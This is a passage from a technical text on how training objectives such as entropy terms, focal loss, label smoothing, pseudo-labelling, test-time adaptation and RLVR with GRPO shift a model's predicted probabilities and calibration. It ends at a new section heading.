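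Unlabelled examples can help only if the inputs carry some information about the labels, so the method needs an assumption. Grandvalet and Bengio assume that the classes overlap little, which means the boundaries between them run through regions with few examples. A classifier is least certain near its boundary, so if the boundary cuts through a dense cluster, many predictions have high entropy. Moving the boundary into a gap between clusters lowers the total entropy.

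Where the classes do overlap, the entropy term exaggerates. Suppose that labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution and that the objective averages each term over its own examples. The expected objective for one event is then

J(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) + λ[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

Its derivative with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)) − λ logit(p). Setting this to zero gives

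q = p − λp(1 − p) logit(p).

When p is above 0.5, the subtracted term is positive, so the best report is higher than the true probability. With λ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the formula gives q = 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.09 × 2.197 = 0.801. The model therefore reports 90% for an event that happens about 80% of the time.

| True probability | Best report, λ = 0.5 | Best report, λ = 1 | Best report, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
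| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.898 or 0.102 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.824 | 0.932 |
| 0.8 | 0.899 | 0.946 | 0.976 |
| 0.95 | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.996 |

For λ below 1, the best report for an even chance is still 0.5, but when q is close to 0.5, the entropy term moves the best report to 1/(1 − λ) times as far from 0.5 as q is. This factor becomes infinite at λ = 1, where the best report for a 51% event is about 65%. Above λ = 1, a report of 0.5 is worse than any nearby report, even when q is exactly 0.5. In that case, two reports are equally good, one on each side of 0.5. With λ = 2, for example, the best reports for the chance that a fair coin lands heads are 90% and 10%.

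The best report always stays on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability, so accuracy does not suffer, but decisions that use a different threshold can. With λ = 0.5, the spam filter from the first section would assign a probability of 0.81 to an email that has a 70% chance of being spam. This is above the filter's threshold of 0.8, so it would delete the email, even though deleting it has an expected loss of 1.2 and keeping it has an expected loss of 0.7.

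Values of λ that look small can have a large effect. Grandvalet and Bengio sum the terms instead of averaging them, so the λ in the derivation corresponds to their λ times the number of unlabelled examples per labelled one. With ten unlabelled examples per labelled one, their λ = 0.1 has the same effect as λ = 1 in the derivation. They also show that self-training, in which a model repeatedly adopts its own confident predictions as labels, is equivalent to setting their λ to 1.

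Their tests used two overlapping clusters of points in 50 dimensions. Averaged over 75 combinations of sample size and overlap, the entropy term reduced the error rate of logistic regression from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% when every example had a label. They then deliberately broke the assumption by running the true boundary through the middle of each cluster. When they chose λ by cross-validation, its values were close to zero, and the error rate was almost the same as with labelled data alone. Cross-validation is therefore a useful safeguard for accuracy, but error rates don't detect exaggerated probabilities if every prediction stays on the correct side of 0.5.

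The derivation assumes that the model can choose p separately for each input. A real network computes all its predictions with the same weights, so lowering the entropy of one prediction changes others, and the formula cannot give the probabilities of a particular network. The derivation also compares the model with the true probabilities, as if training data were unlimited. A network that would otherwise be underconfident, for example because of strong weight decay, could become better calibrated with a small entropy term.

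Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022) point out in *Don't Fear the Unlabelled* that such objectives remain biased estimates of the true loss even with unlimited data. In their small demonstration with two slightly overlapping classes, a network trained only on the labelled examples learned the true probabilities, while the same network trained with an entropy term gave probabilities that were too low over part of the range. They correct the bias by subtracting the same entropy term computed on the labelled examples. If chance alone determines which labels are missing, the two terms cancel on average, and the expected objective is the ordinary log loss.

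Some developers want low entropy. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) adds an entropy penalty to cross-entropy on demonstrations verified as correct, and proves a learning guarantee that cross-entropy alone lacks in that setting. The aim is to output a correct answer, so if several answers are correct, the model does not need to match how often each appears in the data.

### Rewards for being correct

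Reinforcement learning often uses a simpler objective. The model samples an answer, receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and changes its probabilities to raise the expected reward. If it answers "yes" with probability p and "yes" is correct with probability q, the expected reward is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p.

The expected reward is a straight line in p, so it is highest at one end, which is p = 1 when q is above 0.5 and p = 0 when q is below 0.5. For q = 0.6, the line is 0.4 + 0.2p. Answering "yes" 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, and always answering "yes" earns 0.60. The expected reward equals 1 minus the expected absolute error, which the first section showed is not a proper score.

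Here p is the probability of giving one of two answers, and the reward does not score it as a forecast. The expected score is linear in p, so choosing at random is never better than always giving the answer with the higher expected score. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) uses this fact in a proof about prediction algorithms.

The linear reward loses more information than the entropy term. With an entropy term, different true probabilities still lead to different reports, and anyone who knows λ can use the formula to recover q. Under the linear reward, the best report is 1 whether an event's probability is 0.6 or 0.99, so no later recalibration can separate the two cases.

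Accuracy after a cut-off, by contrast, neither encourages nor discourages exaggeration. If the model answers "yes" whenever p is above 0.5, every report from 0.51 to 1 gets the same score of 0.60. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of two spam filters that can have the same accuracy even though one assigns 0.8 to every email.

A small change makes the linear reward proper. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model that chooses among listed options, subtracts the model's probability for the sampled option from the reward. Let option k have probability p_k under the model and d_k in truth. The average update is then

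Σ p_k(d_k − p_k)∇ln p_k = Σ (d_k − p_k)∇p_k = −½∇Σ (p_k − d_k)²,

which moves the model down the slope of half the Brier score. This works because reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed number. If training also differentiated the subtracted probability, the best report for a yes-or-no event with q = 0.8 would be 0.65. In three training runs, the corrected reward gave ECEs of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for supervised training, with similar accuracy. Three runs are few, and the comparison does not include the uncorrected reward.

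Language models can also state their confidence as part of an answer, but a reward for correctness alone does not depend on that confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts a scoring rule for the stated confidence from this reward. Only the scoring rule depends on the stated confidence, so stating confidence honestly is optimal exactly when the rule is proper.

The choice of scoring rule still matters, because the reward also affects which answer the model gives. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the log loss of the stated confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, gets 0, so training favors the wrong answer. With the Brier score in place of the log loss, the rewards are 0.25 and 0, so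 training no longer favors the wrong answer.

These arguments identify the best possible report but do not show that training reaches it. For the linear reward, the slope with respect to the logit is (2q − 1)p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, so progress slows as the report nears certainty. Developers may also stop training early or add terms that keep the model close to its starting point. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how far language models actually concentrate on a few answers. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO, a popular training algorithm, estimates the benefit of each report with a bias toward overconfidence even when the reward is a proper one (the log or Brier score).

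### Objectives that pull toward the middle

Reversing the sign of the entropy term rewards uncertainty. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) subtract β times the entropy from the log loss and call this a confidence penalty. The same derivation now gives q = p − βq(1 − q) logit(q), so the best report q is closer to 0.5 than the true probability p.

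With two classes and a smoothing level ε, label smoothing changes a label of 1 to 1 − ε/2 and a label of 0 to ε/2. Log loss is proper for these altered labels, so the best prediction is their average, (1 − ε)q + ε/2, where q is the true probability that the original label is 1.

Focal loss multiplies the log loss of each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. A positive γ gives little weight to examples that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence, while γ = 0 gives the ordinary log loss. Focal loss was designed for data in which some classes are much rarer than others.

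| True probability | Confidence penalty, β = 0.5 | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.567 | 0.590 | 0.538 |
| 0.8 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.627 |
| 0.95 | 0.838 | 0.905 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.902 | 0.950 | 1 |

None of the three objectives is proper at these settings, and each distorts the reported probabilities differently. With label smoothing, the best report is at most 0.95, even for an event that always happens. The confidence penalty also keeps the best report below 1, but the limit depends strongly on β and is 0.99995 at β = 0.1. Focal loss allows a report of 1 for a certain event but gives very cautious reports for anything less certain.

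Pereyra and colleagues show that label smoothing and the confidence penalty are closely related. Both penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's prediction and a uniform one, but in opposite directions. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) places both in a single family of penalties. Liu, Rony and colleagues write in *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) that all three methods push the differences between logits toward zero, and that a model whose differences reached zero would give every class the same probability. They describe an alternative that penalises only differences larger than a chosen margin. With two classes and a margin of 3, this objective is the ordinary log loss for predicted probabilities between about 0.05 and 0.95, so it is proper within that range.

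Among these objectives, focal loss has the most complete theory. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that minimizing focal loss always identifies the most likely class, but that the loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. For yes-or-no events, the probabilities that minimize it are underconfident except at 0, 0.5 and 1. With more than two classes they can be overconfident, but only when the top probability is below 0.5. A fixed formula recovers the true probabilities from the optimal ones without extra data.

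*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) explains the underconfidence by splitting focal loss into two steps. The first sharpens the model's output with a fixed transformation, and the second applies a proper loss to the result. Training therefore calibrates the sharpened probabilities, but the model is used without the sharpening step, so its raw outputs are underconfident. For binary events, the sharpening step is close to temperature scaling, and at γ = 2 it multiplies the logits by roughly 2.75.

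Objectives with a wrong optimum can still improve calibration, because networks trained on proper losses tend to be overconfident on new data and the two errors can cancel. Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the γ with the lowest ECE was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer network. When they gave the largest network only a tenth of the data, the best γ rose to 3. These results fit the explanation, because larger networks and smaller datasets tend to increase overfitting, and a larger γ pulls predictions more strongly toward the middle.

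The cancellation is unreliable. The formula that undoes the underconfidence greatly improved the ECE of focal-loss networks on a larger set of house-number images, but it worsened the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. In further tests on 30 datasets, cross-entropy was the better choice on most.

Pereyra and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, but they also found that a confidence penalty with β = 2 lowered a language model's perplexity on test data from 78.4 to 74.7. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss, so training with an improper objective improved a proper score of the model's probabilities on new text. The result does not separate calibration from resolution, so we don't know how much of the gain came from better calibration.

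### Overconfidence under a proper loss

The true probabilities minimise cross-entropy only with unlimited data. A training set usually contains each image once, with one label, so a flexible network gets the lowest possible loss by giving every training label a probability of 1, even if similar new images belong to that class only 80% of the time. Focal loss on these data is also lowest at a probability of 1, so the table of its cautious probabilities does not apply to a network that can memorise its training set.

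In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. After the 150th epoch, log loss and ECE on the test images began to rise. The rise in log loss came entirely from misclassified images, as the network became more confident in its wrong answers. They attributed the network's growing confidence to larger weights, which increase the logits.

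They also trained the network with focal loss. Its last-layer weights started out larger than those of the cross-entropy network but ended smaller, and its log loss on misclassified test images rose much less. Under focal loss, the gradient from an example shrinks faster once the network is confident about it, which slows the growth of the weights. These results support the explanation based on growing logits, although focal loss also changes other aspects of training.

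A model can be overconfident even when it is too small to memorise its data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied logistic regression, which multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds up the results and applies the sigmoid function. They generated the labels from a logistic regression model, so the fitted model had the correct form, and they used many more examples than weights. The fitted model was still overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, where n is the number of examples.

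The predicted probabilities are too extreme because the fitted weights are noisy. Noise makes the weight vector too long on average, which moves the logits further from 0, and also turns it away from the true direction. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1, and the fitted one is 10% too long and 18 degrees off. Among cases with a fitted probability of 0.9, the true logits then average about 1.90 instead of 2.20, with some scatter. The sigmoid flattens toward 1, so upward scatter raises the probability by less than downward scatter lowers it. The event happens in only about 87% of these cases.

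The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, no penalty on large weights, and a fixed ratio of features to examples as both grow. In classical theory, where the number of features stays fixed as examples increase, the calibration error shrinks to zero and is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The proof therefore applies when examples per weight stay scarce even as the data grows, and it does not show a fault in log loss. A penalty on large weights generally reduces the error, though the best penalty for calibration may not be the best one for accuracy.

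Simulations with 100 features matched the theory closely, even with only four examples per feature. When Bai and colleagues fitted logistic regression to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, it was also overconfident. This suggests that the effect extends beyond normally distributed inputs, but we can infer little from it about how much of a deep network's overconfidence has the same cause. When they replaced the sigmoid with a specially constructed curve, however, the correctly specified model became slightly underconfident for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

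## Entropy minimisation on unlabelled data

Developers still use entropy terms, even though these favour overstated probabilities, because unlabelled data is plentiful and accuracy often improves. In semi-supervised learning, a network trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In test-time adaptation, a deployed network updates itself on the inputs it receives, without labels. Nothing in the objective then counteracts the entropy term, which is lowest when every prediction is certain. Only limits on which parameters can change, and by how much, keep the predicted probabilities from moving all the way to 0 and 1.

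### Training on the model's own labels

Pseudo-labelling treats the class a network predicts for an unlabelled image as the correct label. FixMatch, a widely used method, makes two versions of each image, one with a slight change such as a crop or a flip and one with heavy distortion. If the network's confidence on the slightly changed version is above a threshold, such as 0.95, its predicted class becomes the training label for the distorted version. FlexMatch and FreeMatch work the same way but adapt the threshold to each class, so they use more images early in training.

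Other methods train on a sharpened set of probabilities instead of a single class. One, UDA, uses a temperature of 0.4, which turns a two-class prediction of 0.6 into a training target of 0.73. If the network learned that target exactly and the method sharpened it again, the next target would be 0.93 and the one after that 0.998. The network would become nearly certain in three rounds without any new evidence. In practice, the labelled examples and the network's other predictions slow this down.

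The threshold selects images by confidence, so it works well only if confidence reflects accuracy. Suppose 1,000 images pass a threshold of 0.95. If the network is calibrated, at most about 50 of them are mislabelled. If it is right on only 80% of them, 200 are mislabelled, and training raises the network's confidence in those errors. Similar images that it also misclassifies then become more likely to pass the threshold in the next round.

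### Calibration in semi-supervised learning

In *Do not trust what you trust*, Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) compared FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch with a network trained on the labelled images alone. Their reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100 show that all three methods were more accurate than this network but worse calibrated. On STL-10, another image dataset, the logits for wrong classes reached about 7.5 in the supervised network and nearly 12.5 with pseudo-labels.

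To fix this, they added a penalty whenever the largest logit exceeded another by more than a set margin, usually 10. The table gives their results for CIFAR-100 with 200 labelled images, averaged over three runs. The last column is based on the assumption that the networks are overconfident in every bin, which makes average confidence equal to accuracy plus ECE.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
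|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 68.7% | 27.8% | 96.5% |
| FixMatch with penalty | 72.4% | 21.6% | 94.0% |
| FlexMatch | 71.7% | 22.0% | 93.7% |
| FlexMatch with penalty | 73.5% | 19.7% | 93.3% |
| FreeMatch | 76.1% | 18.3% | 94.4% |
| FreeMatch with penalty | 78.6% | 14.9% | 93.5% |

Implied confidence is close to 95% in every row, whatever the accuracy. Higher accuracy accounts for roughly 60% to 80% of the penalty's improvement in ECE, and lower confidence accounts for the rest. More labels have a similar effect. FreeMatch's ECE was lower with 400 labelled images, at 11.6%, mostly because the network was right more often.

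The largest improvement was on STL-10 with 40 labelled images, where the penalty reduced FreeMatch's ECE from 10.5% to 3.7%, but only after Mishra and colleagues tuned the margin for that case. This result is less reliable than those figures suggest, because an appendix gives a standard deviation of 5.6 points across the three runs. With bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, the calibration error fell only from 9.4% to 8.4%.

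Label smoothing and focal loss, which pull predictions away from 0 and 1, worsened both calibration and accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels. Adding them to FreeMatch raised its ECE from 18.3% to 23.6% and 24.4% respectively, and its error rate by about five points.

### Shannon entropy and min-entropy

Mishra and colleagues trace the overconfidence to a particular kind of entropy. The earlier sections use Shannon entropy, which depends on all the probabilities, whereas min-entropy is −ln of the largest probability. For a 90/10 prediction, Shannon entropy is 0.325 and min-entropy is 0.105. Both are zero at certainty, and min-entropy never exceeds Shannon entropy.

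If the network predicts the same class for both versions of an image, the log loss against the pseudo-label is the min-entropy of the prediction on the distorted version, which is −ln of its largest probability. After some training, the predicted classes matched for more than 80% of the unlabelled images that passed the threshold. When they differ, the pseudo-label corrects the prediction on the distorted version instead of reinforcing it.

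Lowering min-entropy and lowering Shannon entropy affect different predictions most strongly. With two classes and confidence p, lowering min-entropy pushes the logit toward certainty with strength 1 − p, while lowering Shannon entropy pushes it with strength p(1 − p) logit(p). At p = 0.5 these are 0.5 and 0. Lowering min-entropy therefore makes the network more confident in near-even guesses that lowering Shannon entropy would barely change, and early in training many of those guesses are wrong. Mishra and colleagues conclude that lowering Shannon entropy harms calibration and that lowering min-entropy harms it more.

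Their argument holds for uncertain predictions, but the order reverses above a confidence of about 0.78. At 0.95, the strengths are 0.05 for min-entropy and 0.14 for Shannon entropy. Which penalty moves the best report further also depends on the true probability q. Adding min-entropy with weight λ to the log loss gives a best report of (q + λ)/(1 + λ) when q is above 0.5. With λ = 1, min-entropy moves the best report for q = 0.5 to 0.75 (or 0.25), while Shannon entropy leaves it at 0.5. For q = 0.8, min-entropy gives 0.90 and Shannon entropy gives 0.946.

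Which entropy does more damage therefore depends on the number of uncertain predictions. A confidence threshold does not determine that number, because it applies to the lightly changed image and the network may be much less sure about the distorted one. Mishra and colleagues did not train a network with one entropy in place of the other, so their experiments provide stronger evidence of overconfidence than of its claimed cause.

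### How Tent adapts a deployed model

Test-time adaptation addresses a different problem. The inputs a network receives in use may not resemble its training data, for example because a camera lens gets dirty or the weather changes, and the new images have no labels. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) proposed adapting the network by lowering the Shannon entropy of its predictions on these images.

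Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts a mean from each internal feature, divides by a standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. For each batch of images, Tent takes these steps:

1. It discards the means and standard deviations saved from training and computes new ones from the batch.
2. It makes predictions and calculates their entropy.
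3. It adjusts the scales and shifts to lower that entropy, and uses the new values from the next batch onward.

Tent updates only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. If the network could change each prediction independently, it could minimise entropy by assigning a probability of 1 to whichever class was already ahead. Changing the scales and shifts, however, affects every image in the batch. Tent could still reach a useless solution, since predicting the same class with certainty for every image also gives zero entropy.

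Entropy minimisation can raise accuracy because confident predictions tend to be right more often. Wang and colleagues confirmed this tendency on corrupted CIFAR-100 images and found that heavier corruption increased both entropy and log loss. With two classes, the entropy gradient is zero for an even prediction and largest at a confidence of about 0.82, so moderately confident predictions have the most influence on the shared scales and shifts. If most of these predictions are right, the adjustments that strengthen them should also move uncertain predictions on similar images toward the right class.

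On CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, Tent reduced the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3% at the highest severity. Most of this reduction came from recomputing the means and standard deviations, which lowered the error rate to 17.3% without entropy minimisation. On ImageNet-C, the equivalent set for ImageNet, the error rate averaged over all severities was 49.9% with recomputed statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent.

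Tent does not always help. When Wang and colleagues took a network trained on handwritten digits and adapted it to photographs of house numbers, its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. Most of its initial predictions were wrong, so they were a poor basis for adaptation.

### Calibration before and after adaptation

Whether adaptation harms calibration depends on the comparison. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy and ECE of a 50-layer ResNet and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. They reset Tent before each type of corruption but ran their own method, EATA-C, through all 15 types without a reset.

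| Method | ResNet accuracy | ResNet ECE | Transformer accuracy | Transformer ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.9% | 12.6% | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| New statistics only | 33.7% | 2.7% | – | – |
| Tent | 43.1% | 8.5% | 53.9% | 8.8% |
| EATA-C | 49.5% | 5.7% | 66.7% | 5.1% |

On the ResNet, Tent was better calibrated than the unadapted network, but only because of the new statistics. They cut ECE from 12.6% to 2.7%, and entropy minimisation then raised it to 8.5%. Whether Tent appears to improve or harm calibration therefore depends on whether it is compared with no adaptation or with the new statistics alone.

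The Vision Transformer's normalisation layers compute their statistics separately for each image, so Tent has no outdated statistics to replace, and the comparison isolates the effect of entropy minimisation. Accuracy rose by 14 points and ECE by 1.3 points. Calibration worsened on ten of the fifteen corruption types and improved on the other five. Gaussian noise, where ECE rose from 14.2% to 24.1%, accounted for about half of the average increase.

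Results on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other unusual renderings of ImageNet objects, follow the same pattern. New statistics reduced the ResNet's ECE from 17.7% to 13.4%, but Tent raised it to 17.8%. The transformer's ECE rose from 5.0% to 7.4%.

In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that Tent tripled the initial model's calibration error on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, and that the error rose steadily as the updates continued. The type of noise never changed, so a changing input distribution cannot explain the rise. This is one dataset with one type of corruption, but the increase is similar in proportion to the ResNet's rise from 2.7% to 8.5% on ImageNet-C.

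*Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared its method, AdaContrast, with SHOT, which combines entropy minimisation with pseudo-labels. Both methods adapted networks trained on computer-rendered objects to real photographs from VisDA-C, a benchmark with 12 classes. SHOT was overconfident, with an ECE of 2.97%, while AdaContrast had an ECE of 0.65%. The paper gives no ECE for the unadapted network, so the result does not show that SHOT made calibration worse, although it is often read as evidence that entropy minimisation damages calibration. Both methods also started from networks trained with label smoothing, which may have offset some of the overconfidence.

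AdaContrast stayed well calibrated, which is also evidence against the theory that min-entropy causes miscalibration. It trains on pseudo-labels without a confidence threshold, so its loss includes the same min-entropy term whenever a pseudo-label matches the network's prediction. Two other features may explain its good calibration. It takes each pseudo-label from the average prediction for similar images instead of the prediction for the image itself, and it adds contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent two altered versions of an image similarly and different images differently.

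### Adapting to one image at a time

The MEMO method makes 64 altered copies of a single image, averages the network's predictions on them, and updates the network to lower the entropy of the average. It resets the network after each image, so errors cannot build up from one image to the next. In Tan and colleagues' tests, it still raised the transformer's ECE from 7.5% to 35.6%, while accuracy rose only from 39.8% to 45.6%. Lowering the entropy of one image's prediction immediately before using it can therefore cause severe overconfidence, even without a build-up of errors.

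Test-time prompt tuning applies a similar objective to vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The method adjusts only the vectors that represent the words of the prompt and leaves the network's weights fixed. It usually keeps only the altered copies of the image with the most confident predictions, which favours high confidence even before the update. MEMO's result is a reason to measure calibration after prompt tuning, but the size of the effect may differ because adjusting a prompt is a more limited change to the model.

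### When errors reinforce themselves

Overconfidence can also lower accuracy. An update that strengthens wrong predictions changes the shared parameters, so the model makes more wrong predictions, which the next update then strengthens. In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) observed this when they used Tent to adapt a Vision Transformer to ImageNet-C photographs with simulated snow. The model's accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed, averaging 10.5% over the whole run, compared with 24.5% without adaptation.

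Entropy continues to fall as the predictions get worse, so the training objective cannot be used to detect the problem. Chen and colleagues saw something similar with pseudo-labels. An early version of AdaContrast, without contrastive learning, reached an average accuracy of 86.5%, but only 9.9% at ten times the learning rate, close to the 8.3% expected from guessing among 12 classes. The training loss did not diverge, because the network was fitting its own wrong labels.

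The same experiment shows that the cycle does not always start. Both runs used the same data, initial network and labelling method, but the smaller steps allowed the pseudo-labels to improve before the network had fitted the wrong ones. Adding contrastive learning restored accuracy to 84.3% even at the higher learning rate. It gave the network a way to learn from the images that did not depend entirely on its predicted classes.

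The initial network matters too. Tan and colleagues tested a differently trained Vision Transformer on the same snow corruption, and Tent raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 55.6%. Low initial accuracy does not always lead to collapse. On Gaussian noise, the same transformer improved from 12.9% to 33.4%. The outcome seems to depend on whether the confident predictions, which influence the updates most, are mostly right. A network can misclassify most images and still meet this condition if its wrong predictions have low confidence.

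Long runs are risky because they give errors more time to accumulate. When Tan and colleagues let Tent continue through different types of corruption without a reset, the ResNet's accuracy fell to almost zero after the first three. The transformer, by contrast, improved from 39.8% to 47.0% even on a run of 750,000 images that randomly mixed all 15 types.

Excluding images with uncertain predictions helps, but not reliably, and it leaves confident errors in place. EATA, the predecessor of EATA-C, skips near-duplicate images and those whose predictions have high entropy. On Gaussian noise, the first corruption in the sequence, the transformer reached 50.5% accuracy with EATA, compared with 33.4% with Tent, and its ECE was 10.6% rather than 24.1%. Over the whole sequence without resets, however, EATA's average ECE was 14.6%, about twice that of the unadapted transformer. Zhang and colleagues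 found that Tent still collapsed on snow at several entropy thresholds.

### Repairs

COME (Conservatively Minimizing Entropy) changes the objective in two ways. First, it treats the network's outputs as evidence for each class and adds a "don't know" outcome, which gets more weight when the total evidence is low. The network can then lower its entropy by moving toward "don't know" instead of choosing a class. Second, it treats the overall size of each image's logits as fixed when calculating an update, so minimising entropy no longer pushes the network to make all the logits larger.

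For example, logits of 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.73. Ordinary entropy minimisation could increase them without limit and bring the confidence arbitrarily close to 1. If the length of the pair stays at √5, the logits can differ by at most 3.16, so confidence cannot exceed 0.96. The limit is lower for images with smaller initial logits.

The second change accounts for most of the average benefit. Averaged over the 15 types of corruption, Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 52.8% for Tent, 52.7% with only the "don't know" outcome, 60.9% with only the limit on size, and 61.2% with both. The limit's large effect fits earlier evidence from ordinary training that growing logits drive overconfidence. In the worst case, however, adding the "don't know" outcome to the limit raised accuracy from 25.5% to 51.7%.

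The main results for COME concern error detection, not calibration. They report the share of correct predictions that a confidence cut-off flags when set to catch 95% of errors, so lower is better. This share was 67.5% without adaptation, 70.1% with Tent and 66.5% with COME, which means that confidence separated errors from correct predictions slightly less well with Tent and slightly better with COME. Like AUROC, this measure depends only on the ranking of predictions, so it does not show whether COME's stated probabilities match its accuracy.

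EATA-C addresses calibration directly. It runs both the full network and a version with some layers skipped at random, and trains the partial network to agree with the full one. It lowers the entropy of a prediction when the two predict the same class for an image and raises it when they don't, on the assumption that the image is hard to classify. Like EATA, it leaves out uncertain and repetitive images and discourages changes to parameters that mattered for the original task.

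Raising entropy on disputed images seems to matter for calibration. Tan and colleagues tested the entropy adjustment alone on the transformer, with a reset before each type of corruption. It had almost the same accuracy as Tent (53.4% against 53.9%) but less than half the ECE (4.1% against 8.8%). Training for agreement alone gave 65.6% accuracy and 3.3% ECE, and adding the entropy adjustment reduced ECE to 2.5%.

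EATA-C improved both accuracy and ECE over the unadapted model on both networks, so adaptation can improve one without worsening the other. Recomputing the ResNet's statistics gave a lower ECE than EATA-C, 2.7% against 5.7%, but accuracy was also almost 16 points lower. ECE and accuracy alone are not enough to decide which method gives more useful probabilities, but the Brier score or log loss would help.

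Another approach keeps the adaptation method but replaces its confidence values. A temperature fitted before deployment is a poor choice because the model and its inputs keep changing. In Nam and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 images with changing corruptions, a fixed temperature left an average ECE of 44.4%. Their method, SICL, makes 20 versions of an image's early features, each with a different "style" (brightness, contrast and similar properties). The new confidence is the share of versions that keep the original predicted class.

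A collapsed model might predict the same class for every input, which would look perfectly stable. SICL therefore also distorts the content of the image and lowers the confidence if the prediction does not change. If the class stays the same under 18 of 20 style changes and 5 of 20 content changes, the confidence is 0.9 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.675.

SICL's ECE was on average 13 points lower than that of four other calibration methods, and it was the lowest in 63 of 72 settings. One of the four, with an average ECE of about 32%, inflates the 13-point gap. Against the strongest, SICL's advantage was about 7 points (7.7% against 14.4%). The main comparison omits the adapted models' uncorrected probabilities, so it does not show how much SICL improves on them. SICL also does not change the updates, so an adaptation method that is reinforcing its own errors will continue to do so, although the confidence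 values may reveal the problem.

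## Reinforcement learning that concentrates a language model's answers

Two kinds of reinforcement learning concentrate a language model's probability on fewer answers, one by rewarding correct answers and the other by rewarding confidence. Rewarding confidence extends Tent's idea of lowering entropy without labels. The effect on calibration depends on which number one uses as the model's confidence.

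### Three kinds of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it solves a maths problem in 500 tokens, answers "12" and adds that it is 80% confident. At least three numbers could serve as its confidence in that answer.

The probability of the text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. It is usually tiny, because the same solution can be worded in many ways. If a typical token has a probability of 0.98, a 500-token solution has a probability of about 0.00004. Researchers therefore often use the per-token average, here 0.98, but neither number is the probability that the solution is correct.

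The probability of the answer 12 is the sum of the probabilities of all solutions that end in 12. We can estimate it by sampling many solutions and counting how many end in 12. Reading the probability of the answer token at the end of a single solution takes less compute, but can give a very different number. If 40 of 64 sampled solutions end in 12 and the other 24 end in 15, the sampling estimate is 0.63. Within each solution, however, the answer token may have a probability close to 1, because the reasoning before it already determines the answer.

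Stated confidence is the number the model writes, here 80%. This number is separate from the text of the answers, so training can change it without changing them.

Studies of reinforcement learning do not all measure the same kind of probability. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports both text probability and stated confidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the per-token average, and *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues) uses the probability of the answer token. The theory in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) concerns the total probability of all solutions that reach the same answer.

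### How RLVR works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks where a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to the same question, often eight.
2. The checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not.
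3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage.
4. It raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in the rest. A clipping rule stops pushing a token further once its probability has changed by about 20%.

If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

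### Why the probability concentrates

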